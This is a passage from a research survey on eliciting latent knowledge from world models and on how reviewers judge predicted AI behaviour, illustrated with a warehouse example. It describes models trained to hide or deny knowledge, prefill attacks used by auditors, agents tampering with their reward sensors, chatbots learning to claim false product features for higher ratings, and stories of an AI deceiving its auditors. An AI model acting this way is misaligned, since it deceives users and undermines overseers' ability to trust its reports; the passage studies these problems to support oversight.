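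A probe can also fail when the model does contain the information. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, finds only information stored in a simple form. Retraining the whole network on the labels finds more, but the network may learn the fact during retraining, so success doesn't show that the original model contained it. Roger and colleagues use both methods to get low and high estimates of what it contained.

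Labels are expensive when each harmful example requires breaking a pipe. Engineers could instead bend a few instrumented plates slightly, without cracking them, and use the strain as the label. They could also build pairs of scenes that differ only in the possible cause of harm, as Mootz and colleagues did with the block in the maze. Comparing the latent states of each pair directly would show whether they are identical, in which case no probe can tell the scenes apart.

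Each of these tests checks for one harm, which someone has to think of first. If the labels are good enough to train a probe, the operator can also leave the probe running as an alarm and needs no general solution to ELK. ELK matters most for facts that nobody can label, and the test can't be run for those.

### Experiments with language models

Most elicitation experiments have used language models, where researchers can check the answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, one for each combination of 8 base models and 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

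Mallen and colleagues first checked that the correct answers were present inside the models when the prompt said Bob. A linear probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of about 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. AUROC is the probability that a random true example gets a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

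They then trained probes without labels for Bob, using only Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those scores. When the test questions were no harder than those in training, the best method closed 89% of the gap.

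A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the true answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two are the same for her. This is a version of the choice between translating and simulating. When the name changed to Bob, probes on the middle layers mostly gave the true answer, while those on later layers sometimes gave the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer that performs nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. This is encouraging for ELK, although the alternative to the truth here was a simple copying mistake and not a full imitation of a human observer.

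The label-free methods that Mallen and colleagues tested did worse. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for an internal direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. It closed 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when fitted to all the examples, where not needing labels should have been an advantage.

They also tried to detect untrustworthy answers without finding the correct ones. A detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. It works because the network computes something different when Bob is in the prompt. The camera model in the warehouse computes nothing unusual when the cart crosses the plate, so this kind of detector would have nothing to detect.

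Even a mediocre probe could help a reviewer. Mallen and colleagues note that an ELK method can be useful without being more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. A probe that found only two thirds of the harms the preview leaves out would still be finding harms the reviewer would otherwise have missed.

### Predicting sensors that someone has fooled

Roger and colleagues studied a setting closer to the SmartVault. Their models read a description of some actions and predict the results of several measurements, which are sometimes wrong because the actions tampered with them. In the main dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a vault, represented by a list, starts with a diamond in it, and a protector and a robber then run commands. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, and whether its printed description contains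 the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond but a hard rock remains, and other commands have made the vault always return the right shine and description, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement is wrongly positive. The model is trained to predict the measurements, without the true labels for the untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues then try to recover those labels from the measurements alone. One method trains a probe on cases where the measurements disagree, because disagreement suggests attempted tampering, and applies it to cases where they all agree.

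On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper's results section places them well short of a probe trained on the true labels, but its summary says they nearly match it. Another dataset contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors. The probe for disagreement did best there but was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked the deceptive stories above the honest ones. In a third dataset, the model had to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that pass all their tests, and no method beat the simplest baselines.

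That last failure may come from missing knowledge. The models predicted the test results poorly, and Roger and colleagues say it isn't clear that predicting them requires working out whether the program is correct. If it doesn't, the models may never have contained that information, and a better method of eliciting it would not help.

The probe for disagreement also needs measurements that respond to the harm at least some of the time. Roger and colleagues expect failed attempts at tampering to leave evidence, but a system that isn't trying to tamper, like the cart, may never produce any. If every sensor in the warehouse points at the aisle, all the readings will indicate that the haul went well.

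Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and did not train any system to evade their detectors. A planner that searches for plans that pass its probe could find harmful plans that the probe misses, much as it finds ones that a reviewer misses.

### Secrets that researchers planted

Two 2025 papers test whether auditors can find something that a language model hides. For *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without using it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Both ordinary questioning and methods that read the model's internal activations recovered the word. Later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, by an overlapping team (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), tested three families of models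 that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One model replies in ways that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective methods in every setting were prefill attacks, which don't use the model's internals. The auditor writes the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

Prefill attacks have no obvious counterpart for a world model that outputs latent states, because it produces no reply to prefill. Methods that read internal activations carry over more naturally. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two of them, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a language model's activations. This decoder is similar to the reporter in the SmartVault. *Split Personality Training* itself trains an additional persona inside the model that can draw directly on the model's internal states.

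*MechELK* (2026) combines several such tools in three stages. It locates the internal features that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, tests whether they causally affect the model's behavior, and then amplifies them so that the knowledge appears in the output. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases in which a language model's answer was wrong or evasive. In the other 21.7%, the method may have failed or the model may have lacked the knowledge. A failed probe in the warehouse leaves the same ambiguity.

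This ambiguity hardly arises with the quirky models and the planted secrets, because the researchers put the knowledge there themselves. The success rates therefore measure how well a method finds knowledge that exists, but not how often a world model has predicted the harms missing from its preview.

### World models that take actions as input

None of these language-model experiments used the kind of action-conditioned world model that a planner searches. The vault programs come closest because the model there predicts measurements from a sequence of actions, but no planner chose the actions.

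Robotics researchers have read hazards out of such models, with a narrower aim than ELK. The safety filters that Kim and colleagues built for the wax and the rice already use probes, which are classifiers over the latent state trained on labeled failures. Their mutual-information score is a version of the test for the gauge and camera models. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) extracts the risk of future harm from a frozen model's action-conditioned predictions, so a safety mechanism can intervene selectively.

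*MEND* (2026) tries to do without labels. It scores each predicted latent state for latent hallucination, its term for a prediction that the environment's real dynamics would not allow, such as an agent passing through a wall. It can then correct the suspicious parts of the prediction or save them for retraining, and it uses a decoder only for inspection. This could catch a rollout in which the cart slides through a shelf. But the score can't flag a cracked pipe, because an intact pipe is ordinary in a warehouse and the camera model's latent state is the same whether the pipe is intact or cracked.

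These methods check for a specified harm or an impossible prediction. None of them trains a reporter to answer open questions about a planner's world model and then tests it on cases that human observers would get wrong. Such an experiment seems feasible in simulation, where the true state is always known. Researchers could train a video model on a simulated warehouse, hide some damage from its camera, and measure how often the reporter's answers match the simulator's state and how often they match the footage.

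If a test finds a harm in the latent states, designers may be able to add it to the preview. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trains an image decoder on the latent states of a finished world model, without changing the model, to check whether predicted states still contain recognizable scenes. Designers could train a similar decoder on the gauge model's latent states to color each floor plate by predicted strain, and the reviewer would see a red plate under the cart. A decoder trained on the camera model's latent states would also produce a colored map, because a decoder produces an output for any input, but the colors would reflect the typical strain in its training data rather than the pipe under this plate.

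## Human judgments of imagined behavior

A reviewer who sees a red plate under the cart in the preview and rejects the plan stops one haul. If the system also trains on that verdict, the verdict can change later hauls that nobody reviews. Several methods collect people's judgments of predicted behavior for this purpose, and some newer ones use a language model as the judge. Their experiments are also evidence about previews because, as with previews, a judge sees predicted behavior and the verdict affects what the system does.

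### Model lookahead

An early version of the idea appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of how machine learning systems might cause accidents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives reward for the state it has reached. That is too late if the agent already controls its own reward signal. Amodei and colleagues suggested model lookahead, in which an agent that plans with a model could instead receive reward for the states it expects to reach. The designers could then penalize a plan to take over the reward signal before the agent carries it out.

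Suppose the warehouse robot loses reward whenever a sensor registers damage, and one route would knock the sensor off the wall and break it. The broken sensor would register nothing, so the robot would get full reward for taking that route. Model lookahead instead applies the penalty to the predicted state, in which the sensor lies on the floor. This works only if the model predicts the fall and a person or program recognizes it as bad. Amodei and colleagues described model lookahead briefly and did not test it.

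### ReQueST

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a six-step algorithm that learns from a user's judgments of imagined states. The system must learn from the user which states are good and which are unsafe, and each question takes the user's time.

1. The system takes random actions, records the results and trains a generative model on the recordings.
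2. It searches this model for hypothetical trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that would be useful to ask about.
3. The user labels each step of these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The system trains a reward model, an ensemble of neural networks, to predict the labels.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the user is satisfied with the reward model.
6. The agent then plans with the generative model's predictions and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

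The generative model assigns a probability to every trajectory τ:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × … × p(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Here p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, and the other factors are a world model's predictions of each next state. In step 2, the search produces four kinds of hypothetical, each maximizing a different score J.

| Kind of hypothetical | What J measures | What the user's labels add |
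| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain | disagreement among the reward networks | answers where the networks disagree |
| High reward | predicted reward | corrections where the reward model wrongly rates a behavior as good |
| Low reward | predicted reward with the sign reversed | examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Novel | distance from trajectories the user has already labeled | coverage of behavior that nobody has judged yet |

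The search doesn't maximize J alone. It looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

The term λ log p(τ) keeps the hypotheticals close to the training data. Suppose the generative model gives an ordinary haul a probability of 0.1 (log −2.3) and a haul that topples a shelf a probability of 0.0001 (log −9.2). With λ = 1, the user sees the toppled shelf only if its J is at least 6.9 higher than the ordinary haul's. With λ = 0.1, the difference need only be 0.69. A large λ gives the user realistic scenes that are easy to judge, but it also steers the search away from rare events, and most harms are rare. If the model has no variable for the pipe, no value of λ produces a hypothetical in which the pipe cracks.

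Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labeled steps according to the true reward. In one task, an agent moves around a square with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. It starts in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right, next to the trap, during the test. The baseline methods collected labels only for real behavior in the training setup, which rarely came near the trap. Their reward models classified none of the unsafe states as unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified all of the unsafe states correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

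The state in this task is only the agent's position, so nothing in the generative model marks the trap. The simulated user supplied that information through its labels. A judge can therefore account for a harm that the world model lacks, as long as the judge knows about the harm and it depends on something the model represents. A warehouse reviewer who knew which plates cover shallow pipes could label the cart's positions on those plates as unsafe. A reviewer who did not know would label them as neutral, and the reward model would learn to treat them as neutral.

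The navigation result also depended on setting λ = 0, which removed the term that keeps hypotheticals realistic and let the search place the agent anywhere on the map. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that ReQueST should fail if every step had to follow the model's predictions. In a car racing game, where the training and test scenes were alike, ReQueST worked best when every step had to follow the predictions.

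A test with images of handwritten digits gives less evidence than it seems to about what happens when the generative model lacks knowledge. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, and ReQueST did far better than the baseline. But Reddy and colleagues had trained the generative model on all ten digits, partly so that it could produce the ones in the test. To imitate an unmodeled harm, they would have had to withhold the test digits from the generative model as well.

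### ReQueST with real people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors and the simple tasks with a 3D arena. An agent with a first-person view has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, the distance between two red blocks sets the agent's reward, so the agent can raise its reward by pushing the blocks apart. Model lookahead was supposed to prevent this kind of tampering.

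Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, 160 hours in all, with instructions to stay away from the hazards. The recordings were used to train a world model that predicts video frames of 96 by 72 pixels. Judging the imagined behavior took another 10 hours. For each short clip of predicted video, a contractor drew a curve that rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum near an edge or a red block. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For the next 200, the system searched for behavior that the reward model rated especially high or low.

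In the arena with the open edge, training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training a standard agent by trial and error. All of the remaining events were mistakes contractors made while exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times first. The ReQueST agent ate two on average. In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent mostly tampered with them, and only the ReQueST agent could do the task.

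The most informative result for previews comes from a control experiment in which Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall or a touched block, trained a new world model on the rest, and collected new judgments of its predictions from contractors. The resulting agent was still about as safe as before. The contractors knew that edges are dangerous, and the predicted video showed the agent getting close to one.

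Human judgment can therefore prevent a harm that the model cannot predict, if the video shows the danger approaching and the judge recognizes it. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that either condition can fail. In their example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant, so there is nothing to mark as "too close". They also warn that people may not recognize how future AI systems tamper with their rewards. In the warehouse plate example, neither condition holds for a reviewer who doesn't know about the pipe.

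The experiment also avoided hazards that were out of view at the start. In the arena with the blocks, the agent always began with the blocks visible in its first frame. From other starting points, the world model would "hallucinate" blocks in arbitrary places, because the first frame did not show where they were. A contractor judging such a video would have marked a nonexistent danger and missed the real one.

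Another weakness was that the instructions told contractors to draw a reward of 0, the value for an ordinary scene with no apple in sight, if a video became too blurry to follow. This is reasonable for training an agent to collect apples, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve a plan should count an unreadable video against it, because the reviewer has learned nothing about what will happen.

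The contractors also judged different behavior from what the agent finally pursued. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the system gave when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent learned to collect the bonus by repeatedly walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. The search that produced the contractors' clips used the reward model without the bonus, so it did not favor clips of this trick.

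Rahtz and colleagues considered whether people could verify a finished agent by watching it act inside the learned simulator. This would require predictions that stay coherent for a whole episode and closely match the real environment, and their models' predictions did neither. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colors. The researchers chose some of the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they note would not be possible in a real-world application.

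Video models have improved greatly since then. Better video would have reduced the blur and probably the shimmering apples, but it would not have given the model the location of a block that the camera had not yet seen.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for showing people simulated consequences in *RLHS*. In RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences, people usually rate an AI's advice right after receiving it, so they have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. Training on these ratings then rewards advice that raises expectations. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and collects the rating only after the evaluator has seen the simulated outcome.

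Liang and colleagues study mistaken expectations about the future, whereas Lang and colleagues analyzed a problem in which evaluators see only part of what has already happened.

The main test uses a shopping chatbot. A customer chooses among three options and needs one with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can read the table of each option's features. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In most experiments, a larger language model simulated both the customer and the outcomes.

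Chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to claim features that products did not have. In one set of runs, the customers' ratings rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71. With ratings given after simulated outcomes, utility rose to 0.18. When the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, utility was 0.12. The difference between 0.18 and 0.12 is small enough to be chance, so the experiment supports the claim that rating after simulated outcomes can help even if the AI's own world model does the simulating.

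Their explanation is that the simulator can run without seeing what the chatbot told the customer. Its errors are then independent of the chatbot's words, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This is a sound argument about one kind of incentive. It says nothing about how accurate the simulated outcomes are, and the theorem in the paper doesn't cover that either. With σ as the logistic function, the theorem states that the probability that an evaluator prefers one outcome to another lies between

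σ(β(ΔR − ε)) and σ(β(ΔR + ε)), where ε = γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

ΔR is the difference in total reward between the two outcomes, β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better one, N is the number of later steps the evaluator sees, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The theorem assumes that rewards lie between r_min and r_max and that evaluators choose the better outcome more often when the difference in total reward is larger. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ε falls from about 3.1 after 10 steps to 0.05 after 50, so seeing more of the future brings the evaluator's choice closer to the ideal one.

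The term ε covers only the part of the future that the evaluator doesn't see, and no term covers the gap between the simulated future and the real one. To simplify the mathematics, Liang and colleagues assume that the human and the AI share one world model but hold different beliefs about its current state. In that framework, a missing pipe can appear only as a mistaken belief, and the theorem does not limit how wrong that belief can be.

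In the warehouse, suppose the short route is worth 10 and the longer one 9, as before, but the short route cracks a pipe, which reduces its value by 9. The simulation doesn't show the crack, so the short route appears to be worth 1 more than the longer one. With β = 1, an evaluator who watches both simulated outcomes prefers the short route 73% of the time. An evaluator who saw the real outcomes would value the short route at 1 and prefer it about 0.03% of the time. Showing more simulated steps does not change the 73%.

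Training can also reinforce behavior that scores well only because of the simulator's errors, much as a planner selects plans that its model overrates. Suppose the simulator treats a television whose resolution is "not specified" as 8K. A chatbot that steers customers toward such televisions gets good simulated outcomes and high ratings. It hasn't misled anyone about what it knows, but the customers still end up with the wrong television.

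The shopping test could not expose an unmodeled harm, because the chatbot could read the table containing the feature that decided whether a purchase succeeded. Only the customer lacked this information, so the case resembles an unrendered harm, the kind the method should help with most. A test for unmodeled harms could include a defect that no listing mentions, such as a television that fails after a month, and compare simulated satisfaction with real satisfaction.

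Evaluators can be misled even by a correct simulation if it covers only the option they chose. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes told the customer that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and got the adjustable racks, so the outcome looked fine. Its utility was 0.81, because the cheaper model would also have worked. A preview of a single plan has the same limit, since it can show that the plan succeeds without showing that a safer one exists.

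### A language model that reads rollouts

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, used a model instead of a person to judge a real robot arm's predicted behavior. Their system, FOREWARN, samples 100 action plans from the arm's ordinary controller and groups them into six. A Dreamer-type world model predicts the latent states that would follow each plan. A vision-language model, which normally takes images and text, receives these latent states directly and describes the result in words, such as a robot grasping a cup by its handle. The same model then compares the six descriptions with the user's instructions and picks a plan.

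Wu and colleagues trained the model to describe latent states using descriptions they wrote of what the robot actually did in each recording. They compared the model's descriptions of new plans with those from other setups, including one that gave ordinary video frames to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI.

| What the language model reads | Accurate descriptions, cup task | Accurate descriptions, bag task |
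| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent states computed from the real outcome | 92% | 77% |
| Latent states predicted by the world model (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% |
| Real video of the outcome (GPT-4o) | 61% | 43% |
| Predicted video of the outcome (GPT-4o) | 36% | 33% |
| The planned actions as text, with no prediction | 37% | 36% |

GPT-4o received no special training for this task, and newer models may read such video much better. Its poor score on real video shows that much of the error was its own. But its accuracy on the cup fell from 61% with real video to 36% with predicted video, while the trained reader got 87% from the same world model's latent states. GPT-4o therefore missed some of what the world model predicted, though the experiment doesn't separate information lost in decoding from GPT-4o's own mistakes.

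FOREWARN raised the arm's success rate from 30% to 80% on the cup, from 20% to 70% on a bag of chips, and from 10% to 70% on moving a fork to a bowl. Wu and colleagues then changed the cup task's instructions, telling the system that the handle was covered with oil, so the robot should grip the rim. FOREWARN still succeeded 80% of the time, but the success rate with a classifier trained to predict success from the same latent states fell from 80% to 0%.

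Nothing in the world model's training concerned an oily handle. The language model combined the rollout, which showed where the gripper would go, with the instructions, which described the danger. Similarly, in Rahtz and colleagues' control experiment, the video showed the edge and the contractors knew that falling is bad. This approach works in the warehouse if someone writes "the plate in aisle 3 covers a shallow pipe" into the instructions. Without that sentence, the language model could not tell warehouse A from warehouse B.

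Wu and colleagues traced the system's main failures to imprecise predictions by its world model, which they blame partly on limited training data. They passed only the most likely future to the language model, so a grip that slips one time in fifty would look secure. They also note that the system can't yet handle cases where none of the proposed plans is suitable, whereas a human reviewer can reject them all.

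### Simulating the consequences of advice

A judge can also screen text for harms that develop over months or years. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as a world model of society. Given a question and a draft answer, the model lists events that might follow if someone acted on the answer, then events that might follow from those, and so on. It rates each event's likelihood, severity and time scale. For the highest-ranked events, it names groups of people they would affect and writes feedback from those groups' point of view, which the system uses to revise the answer.

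Sun and colleagues report that their method improved results by more than 20% on 100 new prompts whose harms are indirect. On three existing safety tests, it won an average of more than 70% of comparisons with strong alternatives. It usually won even when one small model, GPT-4o-mini, both wrote the answers and projected the consequences. They argue that the projecting model doesn't need good values because it only has to predict events.

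It does need to estimate which events are likely, and these tests measure that only indirectly. Another language model wrote the 100 prompts, with a human check, so they include only harms that a language model could generate. In the comparisons on existing tests, GPT-4o judged which answer was better. An event that no model predicts would not affect the score. The search also stops at a fixed depth, or earlier if all the newest events seem unlikely, so it may never reach a serious harm that follows an unlikely first event.

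Sun and colleagues motivate their work with a 2006 United States program that was meant to make medicines affordable for older people but unexpectedly made access harder for some with low incomes. A language model trained on text about the program can easily "predict" this side effect by recalling it. A stricter test would use policies whose side effects became known only after the model's training ended, and count how many of those effects appear in its projections.

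Developers could extend this kind of screening from single answers to an AI's whole policy by running the policy many times inside a world model and discarding it if any rollout contained a disaster. But someone has to recognize the disaster in the latent states or their rendering, and there would soon be more rollouts than people can watch. A robot that plans a new action every 16 seconds, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, makes 1,800 plans in an eight-hour shift. If judging each plan took 90 seconds, as judging a short clip did for Rahtz and colleagues' contractors, reviewing one shift would take 45 hours. Training on a limited set of judgments, such as the 10 hours of feedback Rahtz and colleagues used, avoids this workload, but then nobody checks each plan before it runs.

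### How well people notice errors

The example of 1,000 plans assumed that reviewers catch 90% of the harms a preview shows. Liang and colleagues' study of 200 people gives some evidence of how well people spot errors in text. Participants shopped with the help of a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after simulated outcomes. They rated the service from 1 to 5 right after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature they needed, and everyone rated the service again.

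| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one served them much worse. Among users of that chatbot, the early ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. A reviewer who reads a text preview is in a similar position, because a fluent description of an intact pipe reads the same whether or not it is true. The study doesn't show how people react to a wrong simulation, because the outcomes participants saw were correct.

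Liang and colleagues also checked whether their simulated customers judged as people do. In all ten scenarios, the language model's preferred store matched the majority choice of 30 people. A model with a true agreement rate of only 74% would still match all ten 5% of the time. High agreement also has a drawback for oversight, because a machine reviewer that judges as people do will tend to overlook the same problems.

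There is less evidence about predicted video. Rahtz and colleagues trained a small reward model on their contractors' judgments and rechecked the clips where the model and the contractors disagreed most. The contractors tended to have made significant mistakes on the worst of these clips. They also judged distances to apples inconsistently, partly because the predicted video was poor. The study doesn't report what share of dangers the contractors overlooked, so it can't be used to estimate the 90% figure. Researchers could estimate it by mixing predicted videos of known harms into a reviewer's ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

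## Checks that bring in information from outside the model

Planting known harms in a reviewer's queue would measure how well people catch harms that a preview shows, but it would not reveal a harm that the preview omits. Warehouse A and warehouse B have the same model, camera images and plan, so anything the system computes from those three is the same for both. To tell the warehouses apart, someone needs other information, such as a new sensor reading, a trial run or a colleague's memory of the building's drawings. The table lists six checks and the information each adds.

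| Check | New information | Harms it can catch | When | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displayed uncertainty | how well the training data cover the plan | mispredicted effects in unfamiliar situations | before the plan runs | refusals of harmless plans |
| Comparing predictions with outcomes | sensor readings during the run | harms of any kind that reach a sensor | after the harm starts | sensors, false alarms |
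| Small first steps | real outcomes of milder versions | harms of any kind that appear quickly | before the full plan | time, some damage in trials |
| The reviewer's own knowledge | facts about this building | missing variables, mispredicted effects and late harms that the reviewer has reason to expect | before the plan runs | the reviewer's time |
| An AI critic | general knowledge from text | the same harms, but only as possibilities to inspect | before the plan runs | inspections, false alarms |
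| Feedback after the run | reports of real damage | repeats of a harm that somebody noticed | before the next plan | at least one real harm |

### Displayed uncertainty

A preview can include a warning where the model's prediction has little data behind it. One way to produce the warning is to train an ensemble, a group of predictors that start from different random settings and learn from the same recordings. Their predictions are similar where recordings are plentiful but often differ where recordings are scarce, so the size of the difference serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

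Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, compute it for each imagined step:

u = H(average of the K predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

Each of the K predictors gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, and H, the Rényi entropy of order 2, measures how spread out a distribution is. Subtracting the second term removes the spread found in all the predictors' distributions, which comes from chance in the world. For a plate that holds with probability p and otherwise gives way, H is −ln(p² + (1 − p)²). The results for two predictors are as follows.

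| Predictor 1: chance the plate holds | Predictor 2: chance the plate holds | H of the average | Average H | u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If half the plates in the recordings gave way for no visible reason, both predictors learn to predict a 50% chance that a plate will hold. The real reason might be corrosion that the cameras can't detect, but the formula treats the resulting uncertainty as chance and subtracts it. If the recordings never show a plate giving way, both predictors predict 100%. In both cases u is 0 over the dangerous plate. Adding predictors doesn't help, because they all use the same latent state.

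Seo and colleagues use u in a safety filter that overrides an action if it leads toward a known harm or toward a step with u above a threshold. They set the threshold from recordings held back from training. With 99 held-back hauls and a 10% tolerance, for example, they would score each haul by one of its highest values of u and take the 90th smallest score. This limits false alarms on familiar hauls but not missed harms, because limiting those would require recordings of the unfamiliar situations.

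In one of their examples, a simulated vehicle must stay out of a rectangular area, and the training data contain no case of a vehicle entering it. When the world model predicts the result of driving in, the vehicle jumps to a safe place outside. The last frame looks normal, so a program that examines only predicted states will often miss the problem. In a similar test, a check on predicted states alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 0.77, while the ensemble, which evaluates the step from one state to the next, reached 0.94.

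Seo and colleagues also tested each method in 1,000 attempts to have a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known harms only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Known harms and epistemic uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
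| Known harms and total uncertainty, including chance | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

Adding epistemic uncertainty to the filter prevented a third of the failures that the plain filter had let through, but one attempt in five still failed. Seo and colleagues caution that the world model can make wrong predictions even in familiar situations, and that their ensemble, a separate module, may not capture the world model's real uncertainty.

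Running several copies of a large video model takes a lot of computation, so *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small network to a single model. For each small patch of the predicted video, the network estimates the probability q that the patch will match the real one within a set tolerance. One version of the training penalty is (q − y)², where y is 1 if the patch matched and 0 if it did not. If patches of a certain kind match 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network's estimates equal the real frequencies. The system colors the doubtful patches red, so a reviewer could see which parts of the preview to distrust.

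The red patches appeared in sensible places, such as over a green object the model invented in the robot's gripper, a nonexistent carrot the arm picked up in another video, and the area hidden behind a moving arm. Over the whole test set, confidence matched error less closely. The correlation between them, which would be −1 for a perfect match, was −0.37 for one version and −0.17 for a more flexible one. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real trajectories with unfamiliar lighting, backgrounds, clutter, target objects or attachments on the gripper. In their examples, the red areas grow as the video deteriorates. Their theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data.

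The area behind the arm is red because the arm eventually moves away in the training videos, which lets the network learn when the model guessed wrong about what was behind it. But nobody lifts the floor plate in the warehouse recordings, so the real video shows a flat plate whether the pipe underneath is sound or cracked. The network can therefore correctly predict that the plate in the preview will match the plate on camera, and the reviewer would see no red over the broken pipe.

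Another approach is to count recordings. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, estimate how often each action occurs in the training data for a given scene. They then compare the planner with a simple rule that always takes some fixed action b:

certificate = predicted gain over b − model error × gap in coverage

The model error is estimated on held-out clips. The coverage gap is large when the planner and the fixed rule differ on actions that are rare in the data. The model passes if the certificate stays above a small negative tolerance for every b.

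In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed this kind of test had an average regret (the value lost by not taking the best available action) of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the others. For a simulated robot arm, the figures were 0.07 and 0.38. Video quality did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. In one case, a sharp video of the arm reaching its target led to a wrong choice, while another model's video, in which the arm was blurred and doubled, led to the best one.

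The method also calculates how many recordings are missing. Each action needs at least 1/(|B| × M) of the data, where |B| is the number of possible actions and M is the most that training may upweight rare clips. With five routes and M = 10, the minimum share is 2%, or 200 of 10,000 recorded hauls. If only 50 of them took the route over the plate, 150 are missing, and the system would collect them and retrain. A reviewer could also use the count directly, since no video shows that only 50 of 10,000 hauls took this route. But the count covers only differences that were recorded. If nobody recorded the weight of the carts, 200 crossings by light carts would count as enough data for a heavy one.

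### Comparing the preview with what happens

Once the cart moves, the sensors deliver readings that did not exist when the reviewer approved the plan. A program can compare them with the prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) gives the usual form of such an alarm. A function f turns the most recent observations and actions into a score for how far the run departs from normal, and the alarm sounds if

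f(recent observations and actions) > λ

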